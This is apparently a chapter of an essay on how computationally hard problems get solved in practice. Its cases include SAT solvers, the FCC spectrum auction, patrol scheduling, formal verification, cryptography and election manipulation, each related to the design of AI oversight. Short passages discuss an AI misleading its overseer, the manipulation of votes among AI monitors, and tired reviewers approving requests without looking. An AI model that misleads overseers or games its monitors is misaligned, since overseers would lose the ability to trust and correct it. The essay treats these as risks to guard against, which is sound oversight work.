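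For a study with real people, the researchers trained an assistant on a different human model, which combined imitation with planning and built houses at about the pace of real players. Sixteen participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones.

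The experiment shows that a learned assistant can be useful in a game where exact planning is infeasible. But the AI only learns to respond to a fixed human model. Finding the best policy pair would mean optimising the human's behaviour as well, which is the hardest part of the problem. Even with the human model fixed, nobody knows how far the result is from the optimum, though the expert's higher rating suggests it could be improved. Mistakes in the game are also easy to undo, since either player can remove a wrong block.

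### Checking for structure before relying on it

Bach and colleagues recommend observing real inputs and software before choosing the assumptions for a proof. They warn against proving a bound in terms of a convenient parameter and only then looking for reasons the parameter might be small. An overseer could start the same way, by recording what the human sees at each approval, what the AI sees and what happens afterwards. She can then count the distinct displays, compute the rank of the payoff table, or run the check for action-separability.

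Real tables contain estimation errors, which usually give them full rank. The overseer can replace such a table with a similar one of low rank and solve that. If the absolute differences between the two tables' entries add up to 0.01, the resulting design is within 0.02 of the true optimum. She should still keep the limit on disasters separate, since an error of 0.02 could hide a disaster.

Comparing a design's payoff with an upper limit shows how good the design is at minimum, without finding the optimum. In the File Deletion Game, a person who knew both facts would get 2, so a design worth 7/4 gets at least 87.5% of the best possible payoff. In the building game, the payoff with an assistant that knew the plan would be such a limit. A large gap between the design's payoff and the limit doesn't prove that the design is bad, because the limit may be unreachable.

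She can also run the exact method on small versions of the problem and measure how the running time grows. If each added display doubles the time, the method will soon become too slow, however fast it is today. Randomly changing the payoffs can show whether the recorded instances were unusually easy, as long as the changes preserve the zeros and any known relations between the entries.

If the method solves all 1,000 randomly chosen past instances within the time limit, she can be 95% confident that it will fail on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 instances from the same source. When it runs out of time, it needs a safe default, such as waiting for approval. A new model or a redesigned approval screen changes the source, so she would have to repeat the test.

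## Where have people solved problems that were proved hard?

Chip designers, auctioneers, police and programmers have all faced problems that are NP-hard or undecidable in general. Some recorded how often their methods worked and what happened when the methods failed, so an overseer can learn from them what a hardness proof means in practice.

### Satisfiability

After Cook proved satisfiability NP-complete in 1971, many researchers treated it as a problem to avoid. Companies now use programs called SAT solvers to look for faults in chips and software. Buss (2018) writes in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness* that solvers can "almost routinely" handle formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables.

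The formulas are this large because they describe a machine in detail. An AND gate, whose output c is true exactly when its inputs a and b are both true, takes three clauses: "a or not c", "b or not c" and "c or not a or not b". A chip with 10,000 wires, tracked for 50 clock ticks, needs 500,000 variables, one for each wire at each tick. The designer then adds clauses that hold only if a particular fault occurs. If no assignment satisfies the whole formula, the fault can't occur within 50 ticks.

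A solver sets one variable at a time and works out what follows. Whenever all but one of the terms in a clause are false, the last one must be true. If a choice leads to a contradiction, older search methods undo the most recent choice and try the opposite. Clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in the 1990s, also records the reason for the contradiction as a new clause.

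Suppose a formula contains these three clauses among many others:

- not x or y
- not a or not y or z
- not y or not z

The solver makes a true, then sets thirty unrelated variables, then makes x true. The first clause now forces y to be true and the second forces z to be true, but the third forbids y and z from both being true. An older method would make x false. If it later changed any of the thirty unrelated variables, it could try x again and reach the same contradiction, up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) times. Clause learning traces the contradiction back and finds that it depends only on a and y. It adds the clause "not a or not y" and returns to the point where it set a. The new clause makes y false, the first clause then makes x false, and the solver never reaches this contradiction again.

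*SAT evolution* (2023), a summary of the field's history, places clause learning in the "revolution" era. Faster computers alone can't explain the progress in SAT solving, because a computer a million times faster can handle only twenty more variables by exhaustive search. Researchers also compared modern solvers on old hardware with old solvers on modern hardware, and the results confirmed that much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

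Researchers only partly understand why the algorithms work so well. The new clause in the example comes from combining the second and third clauses, a step called resolution. Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche showed in 2009 that a clause-learning solver can match any resolution proof without making it much longer, if it always picks the right variable to set next. But in 2019, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a short resolution proof when one exists, unless P equals NP. Solvers pick variables by rules of thumb, and nobody has fully explained why these rules work well on industrial formulas when the same solvers can fail on much smaller random ones.

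The structure of the formulas must partly explain why solvers succeed. In a chip, the input wires determine everything else, so a solver that has set the inputs can work out the remaining variables without search. But a chip with 100 input wires still has 5,000 free choices over 50 clock ticks, and 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations are far too many to try. The variables in industrial formulas also tend to form clusters with few links between them, but researchers have constructed clustered formulas that are still hard.

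The NP-completeness theorem is consistent with all of this because it is a worst-case result. An overseer can't assume that her own problem will be as easy as a chip designer's, but she can find out with little effort by trying a solver. In the example with three logs and six incidents, each incident becomes a clause that lists the logs covering it. Incident 5 appears only in log B and incident 6 only in log C, so a solver would select both logs without any search. Whether thousands of real logs would be as easy depends on how they overlap.

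### The broadcast spectrum auction

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the frequencies to wireless companies. The stations that stayed on air had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) explains how the auction worked. All three authors consulted on the auction's design.

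Deciding whether a set of stations fits into a set of channels is NP-complete, because colouring a network is a special case of it. The stations are the points, the channels are the colours, and a link joins two stations that can't share a channel. Some pairs also can't use neighbouring channels. With 2,993 stations in the US and Canada and 29 channels, there are 29²⁹⁹³ possible assignments, a number with almost 4,400 digits.

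The auction offered each participating station a high price to go off air, then lowered the offers step by step. A station could leave the auction at any time and keep broadcasting. Before lowering a station's price, the software had to check that there would still be a channel for it alongside all the stations that had left or never joined. If there wasn't, the price froze, and the government bought the station's rights at that price.

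One auction required tens of thousands of these checks, and most depended on the results of earlier ones. The FCC wanted to lower prices at least twice a day, which left about one minute per check.

The FCC first simplified the problem. Counting the viewers affected by interference under a single assignment of channels took days of computer time, so the FCC ruled that a station was adequately protected if no other single station interfered with more than 0.5% of its audience. Several stations together could cause more interference than that, though in simulations the total was never much larger. The rule reduced the problem to about 2.7 million constraints on pairs of stations, which the FCC could compute before the auction began.

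Existing solvers still weren't good enough. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2018) reports tests on 10,000 problems from 20 simulated auctions. A problem that included every station had about 73,000 variables and 2.9 million clauses. The tests left out the easy cases, in which the new station fitted without any other station moving. These made up more than 97% of checks in the main television band. The best of 20 existing solvers settled 80% of the remaining problems within a minute, and running all 20 at once raised this only to 82%. The researchers' own program, SATFC, settled 96%, most in under a second.

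SATFC relied on features of this auction. Every check added one station to a set that already fitted, so the program could begin by moving only the new station's neighbours. It also stored earlier results, and a single result could settle a huge number of later checks. If a set of stations fits, so does every smaller set within it, and if a set doesn't fit, no larger set containing it will. The researchers then had a computer search combinations of 191 settings for eight solvers that worked well together, testing them on problems from the FCC's simulations.

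When a check ran out of time, the auction treated the station as if it didn't fit and froze its price. This could make the government pay too much but could never leave a station without a channel. Newman and colleagues measured the effects of these failures by simulating national auctions using different programs for the checks. The next table includes the easy checks, and its last two columns compare each program with SATFC.

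| Program | Checks settled | Payments to stations | Broadcasting value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 99.90% | 1 | 1 |
| PicoSAT, an existing SAT solver | 99.77% | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimiser | 99.74% | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| Only trying to add the new station | 98.03% | 3.55 | 2.85 |

A program that failed on just 2% of checks more than tripled the auction's cost. The fallback was safe but expensive, because a single timeout could freeze a station's price far above what the station would have accepted.

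The real auction paid $10.05 billion to 175 broadcasters, and the government kept more than $7 billion after costs. These figures show that the auction worked, but they don't measure how often SATFC succeeded in it. The solve rates come from simulations. The cost differences Newman and colleagues report imply that the simulated auctions with SATFC paid stations only about $2 billion to clear the same amount of spectrum. The real bidders and the course of the auction may therefore have differed a good deal from the simulations, and the solve rate may have differed too.

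The designers also avoided a harder problem that they couldn't solve. A well-known type of auction keeps the most valuable possible set of stations on air and calculates each payment as the difference between two optimal totals. Leyton-Brown and colleagues couldn't compute a single national optimum exactly, even with weeks on a computer cluster. Approximate totals wouldn't have helped, because a small error in a total can be far larger than the payment. If the totals are around $10 billion and the correct payment is $1 million, a 1% error in one total is $100 million, or a hundred times the payment.

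The simpler auction could be compared with the optimum only on a smaller problem of 218 stations in and around New York City. The stations it took off air were worth 4.8% more on average than the least valuable set that could have gone, and it paid 24% less than the optimal auction. The NP-completeness theorem covers every possible network of stations, but the FCC had only one network, knew it in advance, and could spend years preparing for the checks it was likely to need.

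### Airport patrols

A police force with too few officers to guard every target can vary its patrols so that an attacker can't predict them. Suppose one patrol has to protect two terminals. The police lose 10 from an attack on terminal A and 5 from an attack on terminal B, but nothing if the patrol is at the terminal attacked. The attacker gains whatever the police lose, and has watched long enough to know how often the patrol visits each terminal. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker chooses B and the police lose 5. If it splits its time equally, the attacker chooses A and the police again lose 5 on average. The best plan is to guard A two thirds of the time, which makes both terminals equally attractive to the attacker and reduces the expected loss to 10/3.

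This is a leader-follower game, in which the police commit to a plan and the attacker responds. The game is easy to solve when there is only one kind of attacker. For each target, a linear program finds the best plan that makes the attacker choose that target, and the police then use the best of these plans. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that the problem becomes NP-hard when there are several kinds of attacker with different aims and the police don't know which they will face. With eight targets, four kinds of attacker have 8⁴ = 4,096 possible combinations of responses, and ten kinds have about a billion.

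Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using the ARMOR program in August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) reports that ARMOR used DOBSS, the fastest solver then known for games with several kinds of attacker. DOBSS gives each kind of attacker a separate choice of target instead of listing every combination of their choices. With eight targets and four kinds of attacker, that takes 32 yes-or-no variables. The running time can still grow exponentially, but an airport has few terminals, and the police only need to distinguish a few kinds of attacker.

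The Federal Air Marshal Service tried a related program, IRIS, for assigning marshals to flights, a problem that can be much larger. If ten teams each take a different one of 100 flights, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of covered flights. But the outcome of an attack depends only on whether the attacked flight has a team on board, so a planner needs only the 100 probabilities of covering each flight, which add up to 10. This shortcut is less useful when each team has to fly a longer tour. Dmytro Korzhyk, Vincent Conitzer and Ronald Parr proved in 2010 that the problem is NP-hard again if one patrol can cover three targets at once.

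It is much less clear whether the programs made anyone safer. Developers used the payoffs in their own models to compare their schedules with alternatives such as choosing targets uniformly at random. A model's optimal plan can't score worse than a uniform one in that model, so this kind of comparison is weak evidence about real attackers. Developers also asked security officials for their opinions, which can show whether a schedule is practical but not whether it deters anyone.

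Attacks are too rare to show whether ARMOR's patrol schedules work. If an airport could expect one attack every 50 years on average, it would have an 82% chance of going ten years without one even if its patrols were useless. The police could also adjust or override ARMOR's schedules, so any result would reflect their decisions as well as the program's output. They solved an NP-hard scheduling problem at the size they needed, but nobody has shown that the payoffs used in the problem were right.

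### Programs with proofs

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever crash, but programmers can still prove that a particular program won't.

Suppose a program rejects any message longer than 64 bytes and copies any other message, one byte at a time, into a 64-byte space. To prove that it never writes past the end of that space, a programmer can use an invariant, a condition that always holds. Here, the invariant is that the number of bytes copied is at most the length of the message, which is at most 64. This is true before the program copies the first byte, and it stays true because the program stops at the end of the message, so the proof covers every possible message. Checking an invariant can be mechanical, but no algorithm can find a suitable one for every program. A programmer who can't find one can add a check or rewrite the program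 until the proof works.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part that controls access to the hardware). Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about half a working day per line of code. The developers designed the kernel and its proof together, so they could avoid features that would have made the kernel harder to verify.

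AI systems have since reduced the need for human labour. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because a small, separately verified program checks every proof. If a model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. The researchers had Claude prove that 123 open-source libraries have certain security properties once compiled. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with automatically generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the typical proof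 is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

The proofs start from the existing tests, each of which passes an arbitrary input to one entry point in a library and looks for a crash. The researchers converted each test into a mathematical statement that no input causes a crash, and Claude had to prove it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. There are roughly 2 to the power 500 million such inputs, so testing could not have covered them all.

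Failed proof attempts can be useful too, since a proof can't succeed if the program has a fault. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

Claude's proofs are narrow, however. A library that always returned the wrong answer could still pass, as long as it didn't crash. The proofs also concern code compiled for RISC-V processors, running on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, while most computers and phones use other types. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the right model and stating what the program should do.

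Even when a computer checks a proof, people may still have to read a lot. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had AI agents verify libsignal, which implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the behaviour of the processor, and a mistake there could make a valid proof meaningless. Those lines alone are three times as long as the code of seL4.

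An overseer could use these methods on the ordinary software around an AI system, such as the code that limits its access to files or carries out a shutdown command. The neural network is much harder to verify, and a proof that the shutdown code works wouldn't show when to use it.

### What happens when the method fails

In all of these cases, people could keep working when the computation didn't finish, although the alternatives weren't equally safe.

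| Task | Sign of failure | What people can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a chip | The solver runs out of time | Split the problem or test more | Delay, or a fault that nobody finds |
| Fitting stations into channels | No answer within a minute | Freeze the station's price | The government may pay too much |
| Scheduling patrols | No optimal schedule in time | Use the best schedule found so far | Targets may have too little protection |
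| Verifying a program | No proof | Rewrite the program or don't certify it | More work, or a useful program rejected |

The auction had the best fallback because its designers wrote it into the rules and made sure that every error had the same, tolerable effect. An AI system that waits for approval whenever its planner runs out of time has a similar fallback, but it could overload reviewers. If the planner runs out of time on 2% of 10,000 actions a day, reviewers have to answer 200 extra requests, and they may start approving them without looking when they get tired.

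Each group also had some control over the problem. The FCC redefined interference, the airport police could limit the kinds of attacker in their model, and programmers can rewrite code that they can't verify. Chip designers have less freedom once a design is finished, but they can check one part at a time. An overseer has similar options if she can limit what an AI system may do or decide what the approval screen shows, but fewer if a developer hands her a finished system with a deadline.

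Mistakes were also easy to detect when the solution was a list of channels, an assignment of variables or a formal proof, because a simple program could check it. The patrol schedules had no such test, because even a correctly calculated schedule could be based on wrong guesses about what attackers want. Much of AI oversight has the same weakness, since its payoffs are often guesses too.

These cases don't show how often people succeed with hard problems, because successes attract more attention than failures. In *SAT Solvers*, Lipton (2009) recounts a workshop where Ed Clarke, a pioneer of hardware verification, and others said their solvers easily handled every instance that arose naturally. But engineers learn which problems their tools can handle and may stop posing the others, so which instances "arise naturally" partly depends on what solvers can do. The 123 verified libraries are also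 a selected sample, since OSS-Fuzz tests more than a thousand projects.

To estimate the success rate fairly, researchers would have to list problems when somebody first needed to solve them, then count how many eventually got usable solutions. The spectrum auction is a tiny version of this test because its designers reported a failure as well as a success. They wanted to solve two hard problems at national scale: checking whether stations fitted into the available channels, and choosing the most valuable set to keep on air. After years of work, they had a good method for the first, but they had to design the auction so that it didn't require solving the second.

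## Where has hardness held in practice, and where was it wrongly relied on?

SAT solvers can check chips described by millions of variables, but they get stuck on some formulas with fewer than 250. A 1985 theorem explains one of these failures.

### Eleven agents and ten reviewers

Eleven AI agents obviously cannot each have their own reviewer for the night if only ten reviewers are on duty. Written as a logical formula, this problem has 110 variables, one for each pairing of an agent with a reviewer. Eleven clauses require every agent to have a reviewer, and another 550 prevent any two agents from sharing one. Logicians call these pigeonhole formulas because the traditional version tries to put n + 1 pigeons into n holes.

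A clause-learning solver reasons by resolution, which combines two clauses into a new one. If it finds that a formula has no solution, the clauses it learned contain a resolution proof of that, so it can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. Standard solvers usually stall between ten and fifteen holes, when the formula has at most 240 variables.

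Linear programming, among other methods, can quickly prove that 11 agents can't each have their own reviewer when there are only 10. Each agent-reviewer pair has a variable that is 1 if the agent gets that reviewer and 0 if not. The variables must add up to at least 11 because every agent needs a reviewer, but to at most 10 because each reviewer takes at most one agent, so the constraints contradict each other. Resolution needs exponentially many clauses to prove this because it can't add up totals and can only combine clauses about particular agents and reviewers.

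Haken's theorem is about a method, resolution, and it lets us predict more than a theorem about a problem usually does. An NP-hardness proof doesn't identify the instances that will defeat a particular program. Haken identified formulas that defeat every solver that relies on resolution, however cleverly it picks its variables, and his proof needed no unproved assumption. An overseer who knows the theorem can predict that such a solver will fail on these formulas before running it.

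She can also avoid it by changing the method, which she couldn't do if the problem had been proved NP-hard. The pattern can be hidden in ordinary problems. For example, if twelve television stations all interfere with one another and only eleven channels are left, the formula for assigning channels contains a pigeonhole formula. Some solvers now look for such patterns first and handle them by counting.

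### Factoring

Much of the internet's security has depended for decades on factoring large numbers being hard, though nobody has proved that it is. In the RSA cryptosystem, published in 1978, the public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor that product can read messages encrypted with the key.

No one is likely to prove that factoring is NP-hard. A number's prime factors show whether it has a divisor between 2 and d, and a computer can check a list of them quickly, so the list is evidence for either a "yes" or a "no". If such a problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have short evidence for a "no", which most researchers doubt.

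Confidence that factoring is hard rests on people's failure to do it quickly, and that evidence has misled experts before. In 1977, *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit challenge number from RSA's inventors, with an estimate that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994, using better algorithms and many computers.

Since then progress has been slower. The public record for the largest challenge number factored stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it rose twice in 16 days. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips.

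These records don't suggest a mathematical breakthrough. By the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the best published method, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. A 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, which fits Weis's warning that many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys. A 2048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. But these figures apply only to this method, and nobody has proved that a better one is impossible. In 1994, Peter Shor found a polynomial-time factoring method for quantum computers, so governments have been preparing "post-quantum" standards based on other problems.

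In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. Their researchers made the discoveries independently while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether factoring has become easier. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

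Newer schemes can have undiscovered weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

An overseer who uses digital signatures to show that nobody has altered an AI's logs is relying on evidence that people have tried to break such signatures for decades without success. That evidence covers only the attacks people tried, so it is weaker when AI systems can try many new kinds of attack.

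### A code built on an NP-complete problem

In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed a cryptosystem based on subset sum, the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Subset sum had already been proved NP-complete.

For example, suppose the recipient starts with the secret list 2, 5, 9, 20, in which each number is larger than the sum of those before it. Subset sum is easy for such lists. A sum of 31 must include 20, because the other numbers add up to only 16. The remaining 11 must include 9, which leaves 2. The recipient then disguises the list by multiplying each number by 15 and keeping the remainder after division by 41. The resulting list, 30, 34, 12, 13, is the public key.

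To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits the total, 55. An eavesdropper must work out which public numbers add up to 55. The recipient multiplies 55 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 15, and divides by 41 to get a remainder of 31. The recipient then uses the secret list to recover the message from 31. Four numbers offer no protection, but Merkle and Hellman suggested using about a hundred.

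Adi Shamir broke the basic version in 1982 without solving subset sum in general. Multiplying the first public number by the secret multiplier gives 30 × 11 = 330, which is 8 × 41 + 2. The remainder is small because the secret list starts with small numbers. The secret fraction 11/41 (0.268) is therefore just above 8/30 (0.267) and, for the same reason, 9/34 (0.265). With a hundred numbers, the first few gaps are extremely small, and very few fractions are that close to a multiple of 1/a for several public numbers a at once. Shamir showed how to find such a fraction in polynomial time. It doesn't have to be the original, because any fraction close enough turns the public list back into an easy one.

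The theorem that subset sum is NP-complete was correct, but it concerned the problem for all possible lists of numbers, and every Merkle-Hellman public key was made by disguising an easy list. Factoring has no such theorem, but encryption based on it has lasted much longer, because multiplying two random large primes seems to produce a number that is hard to factor nearly every time.

Some later cryptosystems have a better foundation. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who could solve random instances of a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) could also find approximate solutions to the worst instances of related problems. The hardness proofs for oversight don't link random instances to the worst ones in this way. Finding the best inspection rule is NP-hard, for example, but that doesn't show how to generate inspection problems that are reliably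 hard.

### Elections that were supposed to be too hard to rig

Political scientists and economists have also treated hardness as protection. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that with three or more possible winners, a voter can sometimes gain by ranking the candidates dishonestly under every voting rule except dictatorship. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that hardness could still protect elections, because a voter might be unable to work out which dishonest ballot would help.

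For many common rules, they found that this is easy. Under the Borda rule with four candidates, each ballot gives its candidates 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Suppose A has 10 points, B has 12, C has 5 and D has 3 before the last vote, and the last voter prefers A, then B, C and D. An honest ballot brings A to 13 and B to 14, so B wins. If the voter ranks B last, A wins by 13 to 12. With twenty candidates there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ballots, but the voter only needs to put the favourite first and then fill each place with any remaining candidate who wouldn't overtake the favourite.

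But Bartholdi and colleagues also found a rule for which choosing the ballot is NP-complete. The rule elects the candidate who wins the most one-to-one contests and breaks ties by how well the defeated opponents did. In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and passes on that candidate's votes.

Piotr Faliszewski and Ariel Procaccia's *AI's War on Manipulation* (2010) reviews two decades of research on using computational hardness to protect elections from manipulation, including growing evidence that worst-case hardness offers little protection. Toby Walsh tested the single transferable vote on random and real elections. In almost every election, a computer could easily find a dishonest ballot that would let a single voter manipulate the result, or prove that none existed.

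Hardness can also disappear when voters' preferences have structure. If all voters rank candidates by how close they are to their own position on a single left-right scale, manipulating several rules goes from NP-hard to polynomial time. Approximation also helps manipulators. Under the Borda rule, finding a successful way to coordinate ballots is NP-hard even for two voters. But if a plan exists for a group of a given size, a simple greedy method finds one that works for a group with one more member.

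Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan gave a more general reason for doubt in 2008. They considered elections with three candidates and random votes, under any rule that treats the candidates alike and isn't close to a dictatorship. If a randomly chosen voter submits a random dishonest ballot, the probability that this gets them a result they prefer shrinks no faster than the inverse of a fixed power of the number of voters. No such rule can therefore make successful manipulation exponentially rare as the number of voters grows. The probability can still be small, so the theorem doesn't show that most elections are easy to manipulate.

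Most of this research assumes that the manipulator knows how everybody else will vote. Voters rarely do, and their uncertainty may protect real elections better than computational difficulty does.

An NP-hardness proof falls far short of what is needed to protect a system from attack. An attacker can skip the hard instances and exploit the easy ones, so nearly every instance has to be hard. The #P-hardness of finding the best disclosure rule is therefore a poor reason to expect that an AI will fail to mislead its overseer. Similarly, if an overseer lets several AI monitors vote on whether an action is safe, using a voting rule that is NP-hard to manipulate doesn't make the vote trustworthy.

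### A hypothesis that fell without practical effect

The Exponential Time Hypothesis set a limit on how fast 3-SAT algorithms could become. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. A method known since 1985 takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or about 10²¹ for 100 variables (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*), and later improvements lowered the base further. The hypothesis, as stated in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), is that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2ᶜⁿ steps, even ignoring factors polynomial in the length of the formula.

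The hypothesis stood for 27 years before an algorithm refuted it. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the idea behind one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a tiny formula that has two clauses, "a or b" and "b or c". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. The clauses share b, so a computer can't count the solutions for each clause separately and multiply. The algorithm gets around this in four steps:

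1. In the second clause, replace b with the mixture (1 − T)b + Tc, where T is an adjustable number, true is 1 and false is 0.
2. Score both clauses for each assignment, multiply the two scores, and add up the products over all eight assignments. The total is 5 − 2T.
3. Set T to 1. The second clause becomes "c or c", so the clauses no longer share a variable. The first has three solutions and the second has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3.
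4. The total is a straight line in T, so its value and slope at T = 1 are enough to work back to T = 0, where the clauses are the original ones and the total is 5.

For a large formula, the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm needs its values and rates of change at many points. No single value of T separates all the clauses, so the algorithm also has to try every combination of some summary figures that link the remaining groups. This extra work grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for any fixed c, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it is enormous for any formula that anyone could write down.

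Szeider's threshold for the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms is 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) later gave a lower threshold for Anthropic's algorithm. The main estimates, listed in the next table, aren't directly comparable, because Majdoddin asks when an algorithm beats the best earlier ones, which is a higher standard than beating exhaustive search.

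| Algorithm and type of formula | Size | What happens at that size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, any formula | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses | It can first do something other than exhaustive search (Szeider) |
| OpenAI's, limited number of clauses per variable | 2 to the power 1 billion variables and clauses | Its proved running time can first beat exhaustive search (Dias and Lima) |
| Anthropic's, one clause per variable | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses | It beats the best earlier algorithms (Majdoddin) |
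| The same, after Majdoddin's improvements | About 2⁴²⁰ clauses | It beats the best earlier algorithms |
| Anthropic's improved algorithm, any 3-SAT formula | About 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables | It beats the best earlier algorithms (an estimate) |

Even the smallest of these, 2⁴²⁰, is about 10¹²⁶, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, but Majdoddin found no improvements that would bring its threshold below about 2³⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰.

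Dias and Lima find a limit for one version of OpenAI's method too. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the cube root of n, even on a simple chain of clauses whose solutions other methods can count easily. People can use these limits, like Haken's theorem, to decide which methods to give up on.

Several researchers have since published simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali aimed for simplicity rather than the best running time, according to *Computational Complexity*. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a later, 18-page elementary proof, which Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published in November. None of this work has produced a faster algorithm for formulas of practical size.

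Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, argues that complexity theorists have lost sight of the practical problems they started from. He recalls that when Jack Edmonds looked for a word for good algorithms in 1965, he began with the dictionary meaning of "efficient", "adequate in operation or performance". The new algorithms don't meet that standard. Recht's complaint is fair for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but less fair for a theorem like Haken's, which matches what solvers do on formulas small enough to print on a page.

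### What the refutation changed

The refutation doesn't give faster algorithms for every NP-complete problem. Computational Complexity notes that the best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for subset sum and 2ⁿ for the travelling salesman problem, because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the lower bounds that relied on ETH need only a small change, although a *WIRED* headline declared decades of computer science research "irrelevant". The paper proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power n¹⁻ᵋ steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent is only slightly smaller than n. If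 n is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, for example, n¹⁻ᵋ is about 933.

For placing guards at road junctions, the old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than the number of junctions. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only those whose exponent grows like a smaller power of that number. It is too weak to separate an exponent of k from one of k log k, so some finer results are lost. It is also unproved, and after October, long survival isn't strong evidence for such a hypothesis.

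At least one conclusion drawn from the old hypothesis turned out to be false. Cluster editing means dividing a network into separate, fully linked groups by adding or removing at most k links. An overseer might use it to sort accounts by which AI agent controls them. For more than a decade, the best algorithm took about 1.62ᵏ steps, plus a polynomial. Researchers had used the hypothesis to rule out an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to construct one from a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT, and the new algorithms are fast enough. In practice, though, the resulting cluster editing algorithm inherits their enormous thresholds.

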